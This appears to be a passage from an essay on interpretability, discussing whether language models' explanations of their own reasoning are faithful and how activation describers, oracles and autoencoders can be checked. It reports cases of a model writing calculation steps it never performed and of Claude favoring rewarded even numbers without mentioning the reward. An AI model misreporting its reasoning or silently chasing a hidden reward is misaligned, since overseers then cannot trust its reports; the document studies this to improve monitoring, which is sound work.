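This is a good defense of monitoring. It helps a learner less, since noticing that a model used a clue is much easier than understanding how the model thinks. It also doesn't cover what a model can do without writing out its steps, such as adding 36 and 59. If OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is right, the range of things models can do this way is growing.

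Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint may make a text incomplete without making it unfaithful, because a model's computation happens in many places at once and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more.

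In the addition example, if Claude had said only that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, its explanation would have been incomplete but true. The explanation it gave was false because it included a step the model did not perform. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a similar case in Claude's written reasoning. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

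### Putting a model's activity into words

Instead of relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, a learner could read descriptions of its internal activity. Researchers have trained models to write such descriptions, but these can also be plausible and false.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared two early methods for describing a model's internal activity in words with a baseline model that had no access to that activity, and neither method did better. A describer can apparently do well by guessing sensibly from the surrounding text, which would teach a learner nothing about the model being described.

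Activation oracles, a newer kind of describer, answer questions about another model's activity. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that current oracles are often vague and sometimes make things up. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may work out what text the other model was reading and answer from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how further training can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. If an oracle can't detect theft, for example, the fact that it doesn't mention theft is no evidence that the other model isn't representing it.

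Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose method trains one model to describe an internal state and another to rebuild the state from the description, measured how well the rebuilding worked:

   score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt state) / (error of always guessing the average state)

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt states gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. Three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

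Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a score shows only that a description identifies the state, not that the description is true. Suppose the describer wrote "a calm night in the vault" whenever the predictor represented a theft, and never otherwise. The other model could learn to rebuild the state from this phrase, and the score would be high, but an owner who read the phrase would be wrongly reassured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the state. They keep the descriptions readable by first training the describer on summaries of text, then penalizing it for drifting too far from that style.

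*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested their descriptions for a hidden code by rewording them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

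The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether Claude's behavior would change to match. When Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activity. About half the time, Claude then ended the second line with words such as "mouse" instead.

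In another test, they asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalized, it gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state clearly affected the choice, but could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. The edit would have the same effect on any of these.

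Comparing the descriptions with the text Claude had been reading showed that many of their claims about the text were false, and training didn't reduce the share of false claims. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. For example, one description correctly indicated that a text was about Korean historical records but named a source that wasn't in it. Claims that recurred from one word to the next were also more likely to be true. Anyone can check claims about the text by reading it, but this doesn't work for claims about what the model is thinking.

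*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing for facts that a model may have worked out but is unlikely to mention. In one test, the model reads English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The researchers know each writer's native language and check whether the description reveals it.

### Learning the wrong concepts

Suppose someone learned how Claude adds entirely from Claude's explanations. She would hear about carrying, a concept she already had, but not about the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5". Even after years of study, she would sincerely endorse the false statement that Claude had carried the 1. Nobody would have lied to her, unlike in the experiments where the model made up reasons for false headlines.

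Testing her on new sums, as one might test a grandmaster on new positions, probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Both she and someone who knew about the two routes would predict that Claude gets 27 + 48 right. Their predictions would differ only about errors. A person who forgets to carry goes wrong only when the ones digits add up to ten or more. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could also go wrong on 32 + 45, where nothing needs carrying. If its estimate were 71 instead of 77, the closest number ending in 7 would be 67. This error would surprise her, but not someone who had studied the computation.

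Addition is a mild case because the method the model describes and the one it uses both aim at the same sum. In the vault example, a learner who relied on plausible explanations could mistake human concepts for the model's and use them to approve plans that the model represents quite differently.

### Checks that don't depend on endorsement

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change something inside the model and see whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their tracing suggested that Claude first represented Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which should not have happened if Texas had played no part.

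This kind of check takes a lot of work and is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the computation behind even a short prompt. The features they change also come from the copy, but they measure the effect on the original. Even when changing a feature has the predicted effect, that doesn't establish what the feature means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions more often mentioned testing when Claude was being tested, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a feature for "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern.

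A cheaper check is to predict what the model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the gain:

   gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In its experiments, another model made the predictions, and models' explanations of themselves did help. When people made the predictions, Hong and Roth found a gain of two points. Their result depended heavily on how the new question differed from the original. People predicted GPT-4's answers with about 80 percent accuracy when the new question changed a word like "all" to "some", but only about 40 percent when it reversed an assumption.

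Testing whether people can predict a model's behavior from an explanation can let an unfaithful explanation pass, as it would with the new sums, and can also reject a faithful one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) notes that an explanation may contain enough information for a machine to predict the model's behavior but not be usable by people. An accurate account of a large network's computation may well have this problem.

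These checks miss different errors, so using several is safer. In one audit, descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it took some English-speaking users for native speakers of another language, which might explain why it sometimes answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. This evidence doesn't depend on whether people find the descriptions convincing.

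### Whether full learning would solve the problem

A learner who met the endorsement standard would not be fooled in this way. She could see the two routes in the computation for 36 + 59 and reject Claude's account without needing an explanation.

It is hard to tell whether a real person has learned the model's concepts. She may feel sure that she has, but Hong and Roth's participants also felt surer after reading explanations that barely helped them. Other learners may agree with her, but majorities were usually wrong in the study by Levy and colleagues. Good predictions of the model's behavior would be better evidence, though someone with similar but wrong concepts might make them too. The strongest evidence would be correct predictions of the effects of changing the model's internal state, but researchers can so far test this only for small pieces of a computation.

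Even fully learning Claude's concepts wouldn't settle every question about how it added. If asked whether Claude took account of the extra ten from 6 + 9, the learner might well say yes, because the estimate of 92 already includes it. If asked whether Claude carried the 1, she would have to decide whether an estimate can count as carrying. Whatever she decided, the person asking would have only her explanation to rely on.
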